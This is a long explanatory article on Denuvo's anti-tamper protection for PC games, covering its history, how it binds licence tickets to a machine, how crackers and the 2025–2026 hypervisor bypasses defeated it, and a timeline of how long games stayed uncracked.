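# Denuvo anti-tamper: protecting software and AI models by delaying the crack

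## What Denuvo is and what its makers promise

Denuvo Anti-Tamper is a commercial product that protects PC games against piracy. Publishers add it to a game's finished program before release. It makes the program hard to analyse or alter, as a pirate must do to turn a bought copy into one that anybody can run. Denuvo Software Solutions of Salzburg, Austria, develops it, and the digital security firm Irdeto bought the company in January 2018. Its customers include Electronic Arts (EA), Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony. The makers have admitted since 2014 that pirates eventually defeat the product on every game, and they sell it for the protection it gives in the weeks or months before that happens.

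### Selling and pirating PC games

Players download most PC games from online stores. The best known is Valve's Steam, though some large publishers have run their own, such as EA's Origin and Ubisoft's Uplay. Even a game bought in a box may still have to be downloaded. According to the trade site Game Developer, the disc of *Metal Gear Solid V: The Phantom Pain* held only an 8.7-megabyte program that installs Steam. Either way, the game ends up on the buyer's computer as files the buyer can copy.

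Stores use digital rights management (DRM) to keep one buyer from passing those files to everyone else. DRM is technology that checks whether a user is entitled to run or view a work. Steam's version launches Steam before the game starts and verifies that the player owns the game. Valve's guidance for developers, Steamworks' *Steam DRM*, says the check stops "extremely casual piracy", such as copying the game's folder to another computer, but warns that a motivated attacker can easily remove it.

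Removing the check is simple in principle. A person who finds it among the game's instructions can change them so that the game starts whatever the result of the check. A crack is an altered copy of the game in which somebody has removed or disabled the protection's checks. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* distinguishes cracking from a bypass, which leaves the game's own code mostly intact and makes the checks pass from outside, for instance by imitating the store and sending the game the reply that a paying customer's copy would receive.

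Once one person cracks a game, every player who can find the download can use it, including the great majority who could never have cracked it themselves. Copying the cracked game costs next to nothing, and file-sharing networks distribute it everywhere. The time the fastest capable group in the world needs to crack a game therefore matters far more to a publisher than the skill of the average pirate.

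There are few such groups, and their motives differ. Parkin (2016), in *Can 'hard to crack' Denuvo win the cat-and-mouse game of PC piracy?*, described some crackers as drawn by the logical puzzle, while the Chinese group 3DM seemed to earn advertising money from the site hosting its cracked files. Reputation also matters to crackers. "For them it's really sport and they are idolised," Elmar Fischer, Denuvo's sales director, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo*, an August 2018 interview.

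Before Denuvo, crackers were defeating every PC game with DRM on the day it came out. Thomas Goebl, a director at the company, told Parkin that piracy groups had automatic tools for removing the stores' licence checks, and that this was one reason for building something stronger. EA asked for a solution and became the first backer.

### Anti-tamper or DRM?

Denuvo left the licence check to the store and tried to stop crackers from getting at it. Software that makes a program hard to analyse or alter is called anti-tamper. In a 2014 statement to the games site DSOGaming, the company wrote that its product "prevents the debugging, reverse engineering and changing of executable files". Debugging means running a program under a tool that can pause it and display its inner state, and reverse engineering means working out from the finished program how it works. The statement added that Denuvo does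 not manage rights in any way and that Anti-Tamper protects the systems that do, such as those of Steam and Origin. In *Don't call it DRM* (Purchese, 2014), the company said that Anti-Tamper would be "completely inert" on a game without digital rights management (DRM).

In 2016, chief executive Reinhard Blaukovitsch described this same division of labour in MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy*. He said that publishers choose whatever DRM they like, and that Denuvo does not interfere with the choice but helps them get more time before somebody cracks the game.

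Denuvo had good reason to care about the term DRM. Kotaku Australia noted in early 2016 that DRM had a historically poor reputation with players, and Denuvo's staff had earlier made SecuROM, one of the products that gave DRM that reputation.

Critics have mostly rejected the distinction between Denuvo and DRM. A columnist for The Escapist argued in 2018 that working DRM needs three parts: one that establishes whether the user is legitimate, one that stops the program if not, and one that keeps a cracker from altering the other two. Denuvo supplies the third. The columnist granted that Denuvo is not DRM, "in the sense that a combination lock is not a safe", but called the distinction pedantic because a cracker has to defeat Denuvo first and finds it the hardest part of the job.

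A stronger reason to doubt the company's description is that a protected game has to go online to collect a ticket, the licence data that Denuvo's server issues for one game on one machine. Issuing that data is close to licence management. Another is that Valve advises developers who combine Steam's check with another protection to apply the check in a mode that switches off its DRM functions. A developer who follows that advice leaves less Steam DRM for Denuvo to guard than the company's account suggests.

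Publishers and journalists are also inconsistent about calling Denuvo DRM. According to Gamepressure's *War without victors*, some publishers list it on their Steam pages as third-party DRM, while others leave it out, apparently because they accept the company's view that it is not DRM. Tom's Hardware calls it both anti-tamper and DRM, and PC Gamer's *It even breaks my heart a bit* uses "Denuvo DRM".

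Denuvo's lawyers have recently come close to describing Anti-Tamper as DRM, as its critics do. In September 2026 the company sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 in a United States federal court. According to Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, the complaint accuses the defendant of having "bypassed DRM restrictions in copyrighted works". Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the 26 games listed in the complaint, so it relies on the American law against breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The wording is consistent with the company's 2014 position if the restrictions are the store's and Denuvo only protected them. But the company is asking the court to treat defeating Anti-Tamper as breaking a lock, which is close to what players have meant by calling it DRM for a decade.

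The distinction between DRM and anti-tamper is still useful for understanding the technology. DRM controls who may play a game, and anti-tamper protects that control from someone who has a copy of the program and wants to change it.

### An attacker who owns the machine

Researchers use the term man-at-the-end attacker for someone who owns the machine on which the protected software runs and can study it without limit. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, contrast this attacker with the more familiar intruder who breaks into other people's computers. The intruder may start with only the access that a web page gives any visitor, while the man-at-the-end attacker has full control of the system from the start, in a private laboratory, with every tool for taking programs apart.

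A cracker works on a copy of the game on their own machine, whereas somebody guessing passwords on a bank's website has to send each guess to the bank. The bank can count the guesses, lock the account after the fifth, keep a record, and change its defences overnight. Nobody at Denuvo sees the cracker's attempts or learns which layers of the protection the cracker already understands. After a failed attempt, the cracker can restore the files and try again as often as they like, because their copy stays as it was on the day of purchase. Everything needed to run the game also has to be present on the machine in some form, since the processor must eventually carry out the game's instructions. The Escapist's columnist compared protecting a game to making a book that the customer can read but cannot see.

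A cracker has to obtain the game and activate it online, which gives Denuvo some information about them. The company hopes that Steam purchase records will help to identify the cracker known as voices38. Even if they do, they won't slow the analysis once the game is running.

According to *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025), the practical protection now available cannot completely prevent man-at-the-end attacks. Some cryptographic methods offer strong guarantees, but Basile and colleagues point out that they slow a program down by orders of magnitude, which rules them out for a game that must draw dozens of images a second. The remaining techniques, such as obfuscation, only delay the attacker. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. In *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software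 Applications* (2025), the task is to choose protections that hold the attacker up for a period the defender specifies, without slowing the software more than the defender will accept.

Much of this literature treats delay as a means to deterrence. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) describes protection as valuable because it delays an attack until it no longer makes economic sense, and Basile and colleagues also write of raising the attacker's costs and lowering the return. This reasoning fits a competitor who wants to steal an algorithm better than it fits game crackers, since a person who cracks for sport or fame may find a harder target more attractive. Denuvo can still delay that person, which is what matters to a game publisher.

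It also matters whether the cracker has to spend that time again on the next game. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Denuvo*, a 2017 interview, Blaukovitsch insisted that no generic method existed and that hackers had to work through each title by hand. He told MCV that when a crack appears, the company analyses it and updates the protection. The update comes too late for the copy already in circulation, but it can help the next release. His claim about generic methods held until December 2025, when a bypass appeared that pirates could adapt to many games.

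### From SecuROM to Irdeto

The people behind Denuvo had also made SecuROM, and had long experience of seeing their protection cracked. They came from DigitalWorks, a unit of Sony's disc-manufacturing subsidiary, Sony DADC. In 2014 the unit's managers bought it from Sony and made it an independent company. "The team is the same," the new firm told Purchese. The licence agreement for *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, an EA game from late that year, still credited the protection to Sony DADC's Austrian branch, as a reader of DSOGaming noticed.

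Most accounts, including Parkin's, say the first game with Denuvo was the football game *FIFA 15*, released in September 2014. But the company told Purchese that its anti-tamper protection had already been on *FIFA 13*, released in 2012, and on *FIFA 14*. Most likely, the technology is older than the company, and *FIFA 15* was the first game released with it after the buyout.

Goebl's account of the design suggests that the team had learned from SecuROM. He told Parkin that the stores' licence systems were already compromised, and that a second layer of DRM would only have inconvenienced customers further. Paying players were not supposed to notice the protection, and developers were supposed to apply it to finished code without rewriting anything.

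By the autumn of 2017, crackers were quickly breaking Denuvo's protection on new games, a period Fischer later called "a rough patch". He said the idea of working with Irdeto came at about that time. Denuvo had 45 employees when Irdeto, which had more than a thousand, bought it in January 2018. Denuvo kept its own technology and could call on Irdeto's engineers for problems its staff could not solve alone.

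### The promise

Denuvo's makers claim only to delay cracks, a more modest promise than the product's reputation suggests. When a crack of *Dragon Age: Inquisition* appeared in December 2014, the company told Purchese that "every protected game eventually gets cracked". Just over a year later, 3DM's founder, known as Bird Sister, announced that in two years there might be no free games left to play. Goebl, however, told Parkin that the company took "a more realistic view" and wanted to delay the first crack, because many people decide during that time to buy the game. Blaukovitsch said in 2017 that there had never been an uncrackable offline copy protection "and there never will be". Fischer told GamesIndustry.biz in 2018 that the goal was still "to protect initial sales".

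Those initial sales fall in the launch window, the first weeks after release, when a game earns most of its revenue. By this standard, Denuvo can succeed even if a game is later cracked. MCV gave the example of *Inside*, a small studio's game that pirates cracked six weeks after launch, when its most important sales period was over. The promise is convenient for the seller, who can keep it even if every protected game is eventually cracked. But it can be tested, because a crack in the first week breaks it, as happened with *Rime* after five days in 2017. Irdeto has since given a figure in Denuvo's *Anti-Piracy* (2023), a sales sheet that advertises an average of 180 days without a crack.

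The commercial argument for Denuvo is that some people who would have downloaded a pirated game will buy it if they are too impatient to wait a few weeks for a free version. Goebl told MCV that once a pirated version exists, the publisher is competing with a free version of its own game. When Futter (2016) asked about revenue in *Game Piracy Isn’t Dead, But It Is On Life Support*, Goebl cited users of piracy forums who had written that they could not wait for the crack and bought the game. Such buyers evidently exist, but a few forum posts cannot show how many there are. Two years later neither Fischer nor his colleague Lucas Catranis of Irdeto could give figures, and Catranis acknowledged that some pirates never intend to pay. The Escapist's columnist thought that pirates in general would play something else rather than pay if they could not get a free copy.

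Three weeks without a crack may pay for Denuvo's protection if Goebl is right, but by the columnist's reasoning even a year earns a publisher very little. The case for Denuvo therefore depends on how long it delays a crack and how much that delay is worth to the publisher.

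## How Denuvo ties a game to a paid copy, and how the tie is broken

The more a cracker has to undo, the longer Denuvo delays the crack. A cracker can defeat a store's licence check by reversing a single yes-or-no decision. Denuvo is harder to defeat because it removes small pieces of data the game needs to run properly, and lets the game rebuild them only on a computer that Denuvo's server has approved.

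### The first launch

One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Maurice Heumann, a developer of DRM software who took apart the protection of *Hogwarts Legacy* and described it in 2024. As 80 Level summarises his findings, the game begins by collecting features of the PC's hardware and software into a fingerprint, a set of readings that together distinguish this computer from others. It also obtains from Steam a proof that the player's account owns the game, and sends both to Denuvo's server. The server passes the proof to Steam for checking. Heumann could not watch that exchange, Tom's Hardware notes, but thought his assumption about it accurate enough to explain how Denuvo works. If Steam confirms the purchase, the server issues a ticket that works only on a computer with exactly that fingerprint. (Heumann and most journalists call this a token, and use "ticket" for Steam's proof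 of purchase.)

The game needs the ticket while it is running as well as to start. According to 80 Level, it uses the ticket to decrypt certain values and keeps checking that the hardware still matches. Notes by the cracking group MKDev, copied to the forum Hack Liberty, give more detail. They say that in selected functions of the game, Denuvo replaces one value with a calculation based on data from the ticket and readings from the machine. The calculation gives the right value only if the two match. Anonymous notes on a forum are a weak source, but these agree with Heumann on the main point, and MKDev later built a working bypass.

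Suppose that a function in a game takes 25 points from the player's health when an enemy hits, and Denuvo removes the 25. On the buyer's computer, one of the hardware readings is 36, so the server puts 61 in the ticket, and the game subtracts 36 from 61 to recover the 25. If the buyer copies the game and the ticket to a friend's computer, where the reading is 40, the same subtraction gives 21. In general, for a missing value *c* and a machine reading *m*, the server issues *t* = *c* + *m* and the game computes *t* − *m*. Denuvo's real calculations are much harder to follow than a subtraction, and a wrong result may crash the game instead of making the enemies weaker. But as in the example, the server needs the fingerprint before it can make the ticket, and a cracker finds no single yes-or-no check to reverse, because the program on the friend's computer runs with wrong numbers instead of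 refusing to run.

Once the server has issued the ticket, the game stores it on the player's PC, as Notebookcheck describes. Later launches can use the stored ticket as long as the machine gives the same readings, although some publishers have recently begun to use tickets that expire after 14 days offline. A new processor or motherboard, or a large update to the operating system or the game, may make the game contact the server again.

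Denuvo also limits activation of one copy to five systems within 24 hours, according to GamingOnLinux (2025). People who run Windows games on Linux use a compatibility layer called Proton, and they often try several Proton versions when a new game runs badly. Denuvo counts each version as a new machine, so somebody who tries too many loses access to the game until the next day. Players who rent a computer over the internet can also reach the limit, probably because each session may start on a different machine. The cloud gaming service Boosteroid tells its customers in *Denuvo launch limitation* that it cannot influence the limit and that they have to wait 24 hours.

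Without a daily limit on activations, a buyer could share an account with thousands of strangers and collect a genuine ticket for each of them. A limit of five a day still allows 150 activations in a month, so people can share accounts, but only on a small scale compared with the spread of a crack.

### What slows the analysis

If a cracker has bought the game, every calculation comes out right on their machine. In principle, they can observe the correct values and write them back into the program. Denuvo's other layers make those values hard to find and understand.

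One layer hides what the protected functions do. Manufacturers publish the instruction language their processors run, and reverse-engineering tools turn it into something a person can read. Denuvo translates parts of the game into a private language that no processor can run directly, and adds a virtual machine, a program that reads the private instructions and performs them one after another. A cracker who pauses the game in one of these parts sees the inner workings of the virtual machine, and has to work out the private language before learning anything about the protected function. According to Tom's Hardware, Denuvo strengthened this layer around 2018 by adding the obfuscation product VMProtect, and crackers again needed weeks or months to crack a game. Interpreting instructions takes longer than running them directly, which is one reason to translate only parts of a game.

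Crackers also have to deal with many separate places in the program. The Russian site SecurityLab wrote in July 2026 that a cracker who understands one Denuvo mechanism still faces hundreds of checks, along with false branches (stretches of code that lead nowhere), and that the protection seldom stops a cracker with a single secret technology. Heumann needed more than 2,000 hooks, points where he diverted the program to his own code, to get *Hogwarts Legacy* running on another computer. A single overlooked check may be enough to spoil a crack, and the failure may not appear until hours into the game.

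Denuvo also goes into each game separately. The functions with missing values are the game's own, so their positions and contents differ between titles, and a list of 2,000 places in *Hogwarts Legacy* is no use for cracking another game. Tom's Hardware adds that developers have to put effort into integrating the protection well, often in the hectic last weeks before release. This suggests that the result varies from game to game, though it fits badly with the company's early promise that developers could apply the protection to finished code without further work.

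Crackers must find the places to change in each game by hand, as the company claimed, but some of what they learn carries over to the next game. *Mass Effect: Andromeda* shipped with an outdated version of Denuvo that crackers had already beaten, according to KitGuru's *Bethesda managed to make Rage 2's Denuvo DRM pointless*, and pirates had it soon afterwards. Knowledge of a version evidently helps with every game that uses it. Experience seems to help even more. A cracker known as Empress needed only a few days for *Hogwarts Legacy*, as reported in TechSpot's *Developer delves into Denuvo DRM to run Hogwarts Legacy*, while Heumann spent about half a year on the same game and got a less complete result. The comparison is slightly unfair to Heumann, who wanted to understand the protection rather than release a pirated game.

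### Three ways to break the tie

Attackers can remove the checks from a game, give it licence data that passes them, or falsify the information the checks read from the machine. For a publisher, these methods differ mainly in whether they are class breaks, which defeat every product that uses the same protection.

| Method | Work for each game | What it demands of the pirate's user | Class break? |
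|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the checks | Days to months of expert analysis | Trust in the download | No, though knowledge and experience carry over |
| Supplying valid licence data | About half a year in Heumann's case, which reused a genuine ticket | In principle, trust in the download | Only if somebody could issue tickets in the server's place |
| Deceiving the checks from beneath the operating system | Hours, once the method existed | Switching off major security features and installing a stranger's hypervisor | Yes, for nearly all single-player games |

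Removing the checks produces a crack in the strict sense, which players can download and use without doing any of the cracking themselves. Such cracks are popular because, as Van der Sar points out, they do not require users to turn off any Windows security features. But few people had the expertise to make them. Tom's Hardware writes that apparently only two people were working on Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, first Empress and then voices38, and most protected games stayed uncracked. A cracker who spent two months on one game was not working on the others, so the shortage of crackers protected games in addition to Denuvo itself.

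A more elegant attack would be to produce valid licence data. Somebody able to issue tickets as Denuvo's server does could give every player a ticket for their own machine and leave the game's code untouched. Whether this would open one game or all of them depends on how much of the secret information behind the tickets is shared between games, which Denuvo has no reason to publish. In the nearest documented attempt, Heumann reused a genuine ticket rather than making one, and changed the running game so that the ticket also worked on other PCs. To do this he had to find the places where the game read the fingerprint, which is much of what a cracker has to do anyway, and his work applied to only one game. A copied ticket would be even less useful if tickets expired.

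### The hypervisor bypass

Software runs at different levels of privilege on a processor. Games and other ordinary programs have the least. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has more and can inspect or change what those programs do. A hypervisor has still more, because it runs beneath the operating system and controls how the hardware appears to that system. Hypervisors have legitimate uses. Data centres use them to run several operating systems on one computer, and according to Tom's Hardware, Windows 11 normally runs on top of Microsoft's own hypervisor on current PCs.

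Denuvo runs as an ordinary program and installs no driver, so everything it reads about the machine comes through the layers below it. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026), the bypass uses a hypervisor made by the pirates, which intercepts some of the processor instructions that Denuvo uses for its checks and returns false data. The checks then run normally and pass. In the invented example above, the friend's computer still has a true reading of 40, but the game receives 36 and arrives at 25.

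Most of Denuvo's layers do not help against a bypass. The private language, the false branches and the hundreds of scattered checks make the calculation hard to understand or change, but a bypass does not need to change it, only to supply it with false data. Even if a developer doubled the number of checks, the same false data would pass them as long as the new checks relied on the same kinds of readings.

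In December 2025, MKDev showed that the method worked with a bypass for *Persona 5 Royal*, and published documentation of how it worked. The documentation may have mattered as much as the bypass, because it let several groups use someone else's research without the rare skills that Empress and voices38 had. The groups started with *Borderlands 4*, and by March 2026 they were releasing bypassed copies of new games on launch day. TechSpot reported that one group, DenuvOwO, was putting out tens of bypassed games a day.

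This was worse for publishers than any previous crack because a new game no longer had to wait behind a backlog of others to be cracked. Suppose a cracker working alone needs two months for each of a hundred protected games. Cracking them all takes nearly seventeen years, and publishers release many more in that time. If adapting a bypass takes three hours per game, the same hundred games take 300 hours, or about two months of ordinary working days. These figures are only illustrative, but TorrentFreak measured the old method in months and the new one in hours.

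By spring, crackers were claiming to have bypassed every Denuvo game that does not need a virtual reality headset, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. HotHardware put it a little more carefully, saying that every single-player, non-VR title could now be "cracked or bypassed", which also covers games with an ordinary crack. The crackers have a reputation to gain from the claim, but the stream of releases makes it plausible. It leaves out games that depend on their publishers' servers, for which neither a crack nor a bypass is much use. PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019) had made the same point about *The Division 2*, whose online features made cracking it especially difficult or pointless. TorrentFreak noted that the new releases also got past other DRM software.

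Sources disagree on whether Denuvo can detect such a hypervisor. Kirigiri, who released some of the bypasses, argued that it never properly will, because an ordinary program cannot inspect what runs below Windows. TorrentFreak was less sure. A program can, for example, measure the extra time that an intercepted instruction takes. Irdeto said that it was working on a countermeasure that would not require moving Denuvo below the kernel.

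Journalists often call these bypasses cracks, and one TweakTown headline uses both words, *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*. The difference matters in practice because Denuvo is still present and running in a bypassed game. Tom's Hardware expects this to make such copies hard to preserve, since Denuvo's activation servers will one day disappear. Bypassed games also require far more of the player than cracked ones.

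### What the bypass asks of its users

The pirates' hypervisor has to run in a part of the system that Windows is designed to protect from unknown software, so players had to turn off much of that protection to use the early bypasses. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* lists four features they had to turn off. One separates Windows from the functions that enforce its security, so that a program that takes over Windows does not also control those functions. Another keeps login credentials in an isolated container. A third accepts drivers, which operate devices with the kernel's privileges, only if they carry a digital signature that can be traced to an identifiable developer. The fourth blocks unsigned code from the kernel and prevents programs from modifying code that Windows has already accepted. The first version of the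 bypass also required users to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts before Windows does.

With these features off, any malicious program on the computer, even one unrelated to the game, can take over the machine in ways that antivirus software will probably miss. The hypervisor is also dangerous, because it has complete access to the machine and its users know its authors only by pseudonyms. Even honest authors can introduce flaws by mistake. The administrator of the forum where most of the development took place warned that a serious flaw in the hypervisor could give an attacker "maximum and undetectable access", even if the user had compiled it from published source code.

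Irdeto issued similar warnings. It had an obvious interest in scaring people away from the bypass, but here its opponents agreed with it. FitGirl, one of the best-known distributors of pirated games, who compresses them into smaller downloads, at first refused to carry bypassed games and wrote that no game was worth the possible damage. She began carrying them once the bypass no longer required users to turn off Secure Boot, but labelled them clearly and promised to replace each one with an ordinary crack if one appeared. At the end of March 2026, TorrentFreak knew of no major incident connected with the bypasses. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the method had been in wide use for only a few weeks and an attack at this level may leave few traces.

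The bypass ran fairly reliably on computers with AMD processors, but owners of Intel machines had crashes and poor performance. Some made further risky changes to avoid these problems.

Its makers told users to restore the security features after each session, which meant restarting the computer every time. Tom's Hardware doubted that many would bother. Players who already kept these features off had less to lose. One reader commented under the article that they had turned off all the listed features long ago, partly because some slowed down games, but would not have installed a hypervisor made by pirates.

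So the bypass moved part of the burden of piracy from the cracker to the player. An ordinary crack takes one expert months to make but puts little burden on its users. A bypass can be prepared in hours, but it exposes the computer of everyone who uses it. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* asked whether the idea of protecting early sales had collapsed. It had for players willing to accept the risk, since they could get a new game free on the first day. More cautious pirates still had to wait for a crack, which Denuvo continued to delay. No source gives the number of people in each group, so nobody can say how much of the launch window the bypass took away.

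Bypasses may also become easier to use. In July 2026 the Chinese games site 3DM reported, in *虚拟机攻破D加密或有重大突破 能像传统破解一样运行* (2026), that DenuvOwO was testing a version for Windows that would need neither a restart nor any change to the security features. The group demonstrated it with *007 First Light*. An earlier attempt had failed because Windows detected the interference and crashed during play. If the new version worked reliably, a bypass would be about as convenient as a crack and would keep its speed. In September, though, a piracy group known for hypervisor bypasses shut down, and one member cited concern about legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). The documentation from December 2025 had been public for nine months by then, so others could continue the work.

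Meanwhile, demand for ordinary cracks stayed high, and the supply grew. Early in September 2026 voices38 released five in a single day, and another cracker, 0xZeOn, added a sixth. The Ukrainian site InternetUA suggested that voices38 had improved their tools so much that the process was now practically universal. If so, the old method would also be turning into a class break, but without the security risks. The evidence is thin. Release dates don't show how long the work took, and most of the six games were years old, so voices38 may have been saving up finished cracks. But one person who had taken months over a game was now releasing cracks in batches, and better tools are probably part of the reason.

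### Failures by mistake

Some publishers have released a game both with and without Denuvo, which let crackers work on the unprotected version. In May 2019 Bethesda released the shooter *Rage 2* on Steam with Denuvo and in its own online store without it. KitGuru reported that the version in Bethesda's store was protected only by the store's online check. Crackers removed that check in less than a day and never had to break Denuvo. PC Gamer could not tell whether Bethesda had left Denuvo out by mistake or on purpose. DSOGaming suspected a mistake, and guessed that the Steam version used the latest Denuvo, which nobody had yet cracked. If that is right, Bethesda accidentally gave up whatever delay it had paid for.

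Other publishers had already made the same mistake. An unprotected copy of *Devil May Cry 5* got out two months earlier, with the same result on the first day, and DSOGaming also mentions the remake of *Resident Evil 2*. These errors are easy to make because a large game exists in many versions, for different stores, regions, reviewers and testers, and all of them need the protection. Pirates need only one unprotected version, however well the others are protected.

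After *Rage 2* was cracked, only people who had bought the game on Steam were still running Denuvo. Bethesda removed it from the Steam version two days after release, writing in the patch notes, "We saw a few requests" (GameWatcher, 2019).

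## How long protected games have stayed uncracked, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo has kept some games uncracked for more than three years, but pirates were playing a few others before they went on sale. The table lists 20 protected games in order of their official PC release, with bypasses and cracks in separate columns. A dash means there was no separate bypass or crack, or none with a reliable date.

| Game | PC release | First public bypass | First public crack |
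|---|---|---|---|
| *Dragon Age: Inquisition* | 18 November 2014 | – | December 2014 (2 to 4 weeks) |
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | 28 January 2016 | – | August 2016 (6 to 7 months) |
| *Doom* | 13 May 2016 | August 2016 (about 3 months) | Later in 2016 |
| *Inside* | 7 July 2016 | – | August 2016 (6 weeks) |
| *Rime* | 26 May 2017 | – | 31 May 2017 (5 days) |
| *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* | 10 October 2017 | – | Within about a day |
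| *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* | 17 October 2017 | – | Within about a day |
| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | 27 October 2017 | – | Early February 2018 (just over 3 months) |
| *Hitman 2* | 13 November 2018 | – | 10 November 2018 (3 days before release) |
| *Metro Exodus* | 15 February 2019 | – | February 2019 (within a week) |
| *Persona 5 Royal* | 21 October 2022 | December 2025 (just over 3 years) | – |
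| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 10 February 2023 | – | February 2023 (about 2 weeks) |
| *Persona 3 Reload* | 2 February 2024 | By spring 2026 | 5 September 2026 (2 years 7 months) |
| *Star Wars Outlaws* | 30 August 2024 | By spring 2026 | 5 September 2026 (2 years) |
| *Doom: The Dark Ages* | 15 May 2025 | – | March 2026 (about 10 months) |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | 27 February 2026 | Same day (about an hour) | Mid-April 2026 (about 6 weeks) |
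| *Crimson Desert* | 19 March 2026 | Same day | – |
| *Pragmata* | 17 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 (1 day before release) | May 2026 (about a month) |
| *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | 22 May 2026 | – | Same day |
| *Phantom Blade Zero* | 29 October 2026 | Same day | By 23 November 2026 (25 days) |

### From 2014 to 2019

On 1 December 2014 the Chinese group 3DM announced that it had beaten Denuvo and would release cracks of *FIFA 15*, *Dragon Age: Inquisition* and *Lords of the Fallen*. Tom's Hardware says crackers needed about a month, which was almost unheard of at the time. That is roughly right for *Dragon Age*, though some accounts say two weeks. But *FIFA 15* had been on sale since September, so its protection had lasted more than two months.

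Denuvo's next version was much harder to crack. *Just Cause 3* came out on 1 December 2015, and early in January 3DM's founder said that the group had nearly given up on it and predicted that there might soon be no free games left. In February 3DM stopped work on Denuvo and on all single-player games for a year, to see whether sales in China would rise without its cracks. The strength of the protection was only part of the reason it stopped.

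Tom's Hardware says the 2016 version was immune to cracking for about a year and a half. That seems too long, because crackers were already having some success in the summer of 2016. According to the games wiki Codex Gamicus, a cracker called Voksi released a bypass for *Doom* that August, and bypasses for many other protected games followed within days. Denuvo closed the hole three days after the first bypass, but the group CPY then fully cracked *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, *Inside* and *Doom*. The year-and-a-half figure makes sense only as the time until launch-day cracks became common again in 2017.

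By October 2017, crackers were breaking big new releases within about a day. *Assassin's Creed Origins* came out that month and stayed uncracked until February 2018. Its publisher, Ubisoft, had wrapped Denuvo in the obfuscation product VMProtect and added the DRM of its own store. These extra layers probably explain much of the difference between it and the other releases of that autumn, although one game is limited evidence.

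Results in 2018 were mixed. CPY cracked *Far Cry 5* within about five weeks of its March release. *Final Fantasy XV* was cracked four days before its PC release, and *Hitman 2* three days before its official date. Some *Hitman 2* pre-orders included early access, which let crackers get a copy before that date. In early 2019, *Metro Exodus*, the remake of *Resident Evil 2* and several others lasted less than a week. *Final Fantasy XV* and *Hitman 2* don't fit Tom's Hardware's account of an orderly alternation, with Denuvo ahead from about 2018 and crackers catching up in 2019. Protection could last much longer for one game than for another released in the same season, depending on the Denuvo version and what else the publisher had added.

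### From 2020 to 2025

Denuvo then had its longest period of strength. Most protected games stayed uncracked, and crackers usually broke the others only long after release. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo’s Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?* credits Denuvo with slowing cracks for years, until new methods emerged. *Hogwarts Legacy* was a prominent exception: Empress broke it in about two weeks, so a sufficiently skilled person could still defeat the protection of that time.

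For most of these years, apparently only one person in the world, Empress, publicly cracked current versions of Denuvo, and possibly nobody did when Empress was not working. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика*, which reports a tally by the distributor FitGirl, starts counting cracks by voices38, the other active cracker of the period, on 14 October 2025. In an article on the crack of *Doom: The Dark Ages*, TechSpot also wrote that voices38 had begun releasing cracks only a few months earlier.

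### Two clocks in 2026

Since December 2025, pirates have been able to use a hypervisor bypass instead of a crack. The bypass runs beneath the operating system and feeds false information to Denuvo's checks. Many players would not accept its security risks, so it makes sense to measure the time to a bypass and the time to a crack separately.

The bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* took about an hour according to Tom's Hardware, and a few hours according to TechSpot. Voices38's full crack followed in mid-April, which DSOGaming counted as one and a half months after release and called record time for the cracker. By the standard of Denuvo's own promise, the protection failed against pirates willing to switch off Windows' defences, who got the game on the first day, but did reasonably well against more cautious ones, who waited about six weeks.

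*Pragmata*, another Capcom game, was both bypassed and fully cracked sooner. Pirates could play it the day before its release. DSOGaming considered this a far heavier blow than earlier bypasses, which it said had typically come a day or two after release. InternetUA reports that voices38 then needed only a month for the full crack. On 22 May the same cracker released a full crack of *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on launch day, so even pirates wary of bypasses did not have to wait. The most recent precedent was *Hitman 2*, seven and a half years earlier, excluding games like *Rage 2* that had an unprotected copy in circulation.

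Pirates were also working through the older games. Flores, in *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games*, reports that 52 protected games were left about a month before the last was cracked. By 29 April, the only uncracked single-player games were virtual reality (VR) titles, according to Fontana (2026). PCGamesN also reported that milestone, and about a week later its *Things go from bad to worse for Denuvo* reported that the VR games had been cracked too, citing CrackWatch, a Reddit forum whose members track cracks. According to Flores, the only Denuvo games still safe were those not yet released.

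DenuvOwO, the group that had made most of the bypasses, shut down in September that year, and for a while new games seem to have been safe from release-day bypasses. PlayGround.ru's *У Irdeto опять проблемы* describes the bypass of *Final Fantasy Resonance* as the return of a cracker called ARTIFACT after several weeks. When ARTIFACT bypassed *Phantom Blade Zero* on its release day, 29 October, PlayGround.ru announced in the headline of *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* that launch-day breaks were back.

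The pause has two possible causes, either of which could have delayed pirates for a few weeks. They had lost their most productive group, and Denuvo had added a defence against hypervisors to its latest version. PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили крякфиксы для гипервизор-взломов с последней Denuvo*, a report on fixes for bypasses that kept crashing, mentions this defence. ARTIFACT did bypass the new version, so the defence delayed pirates at most.

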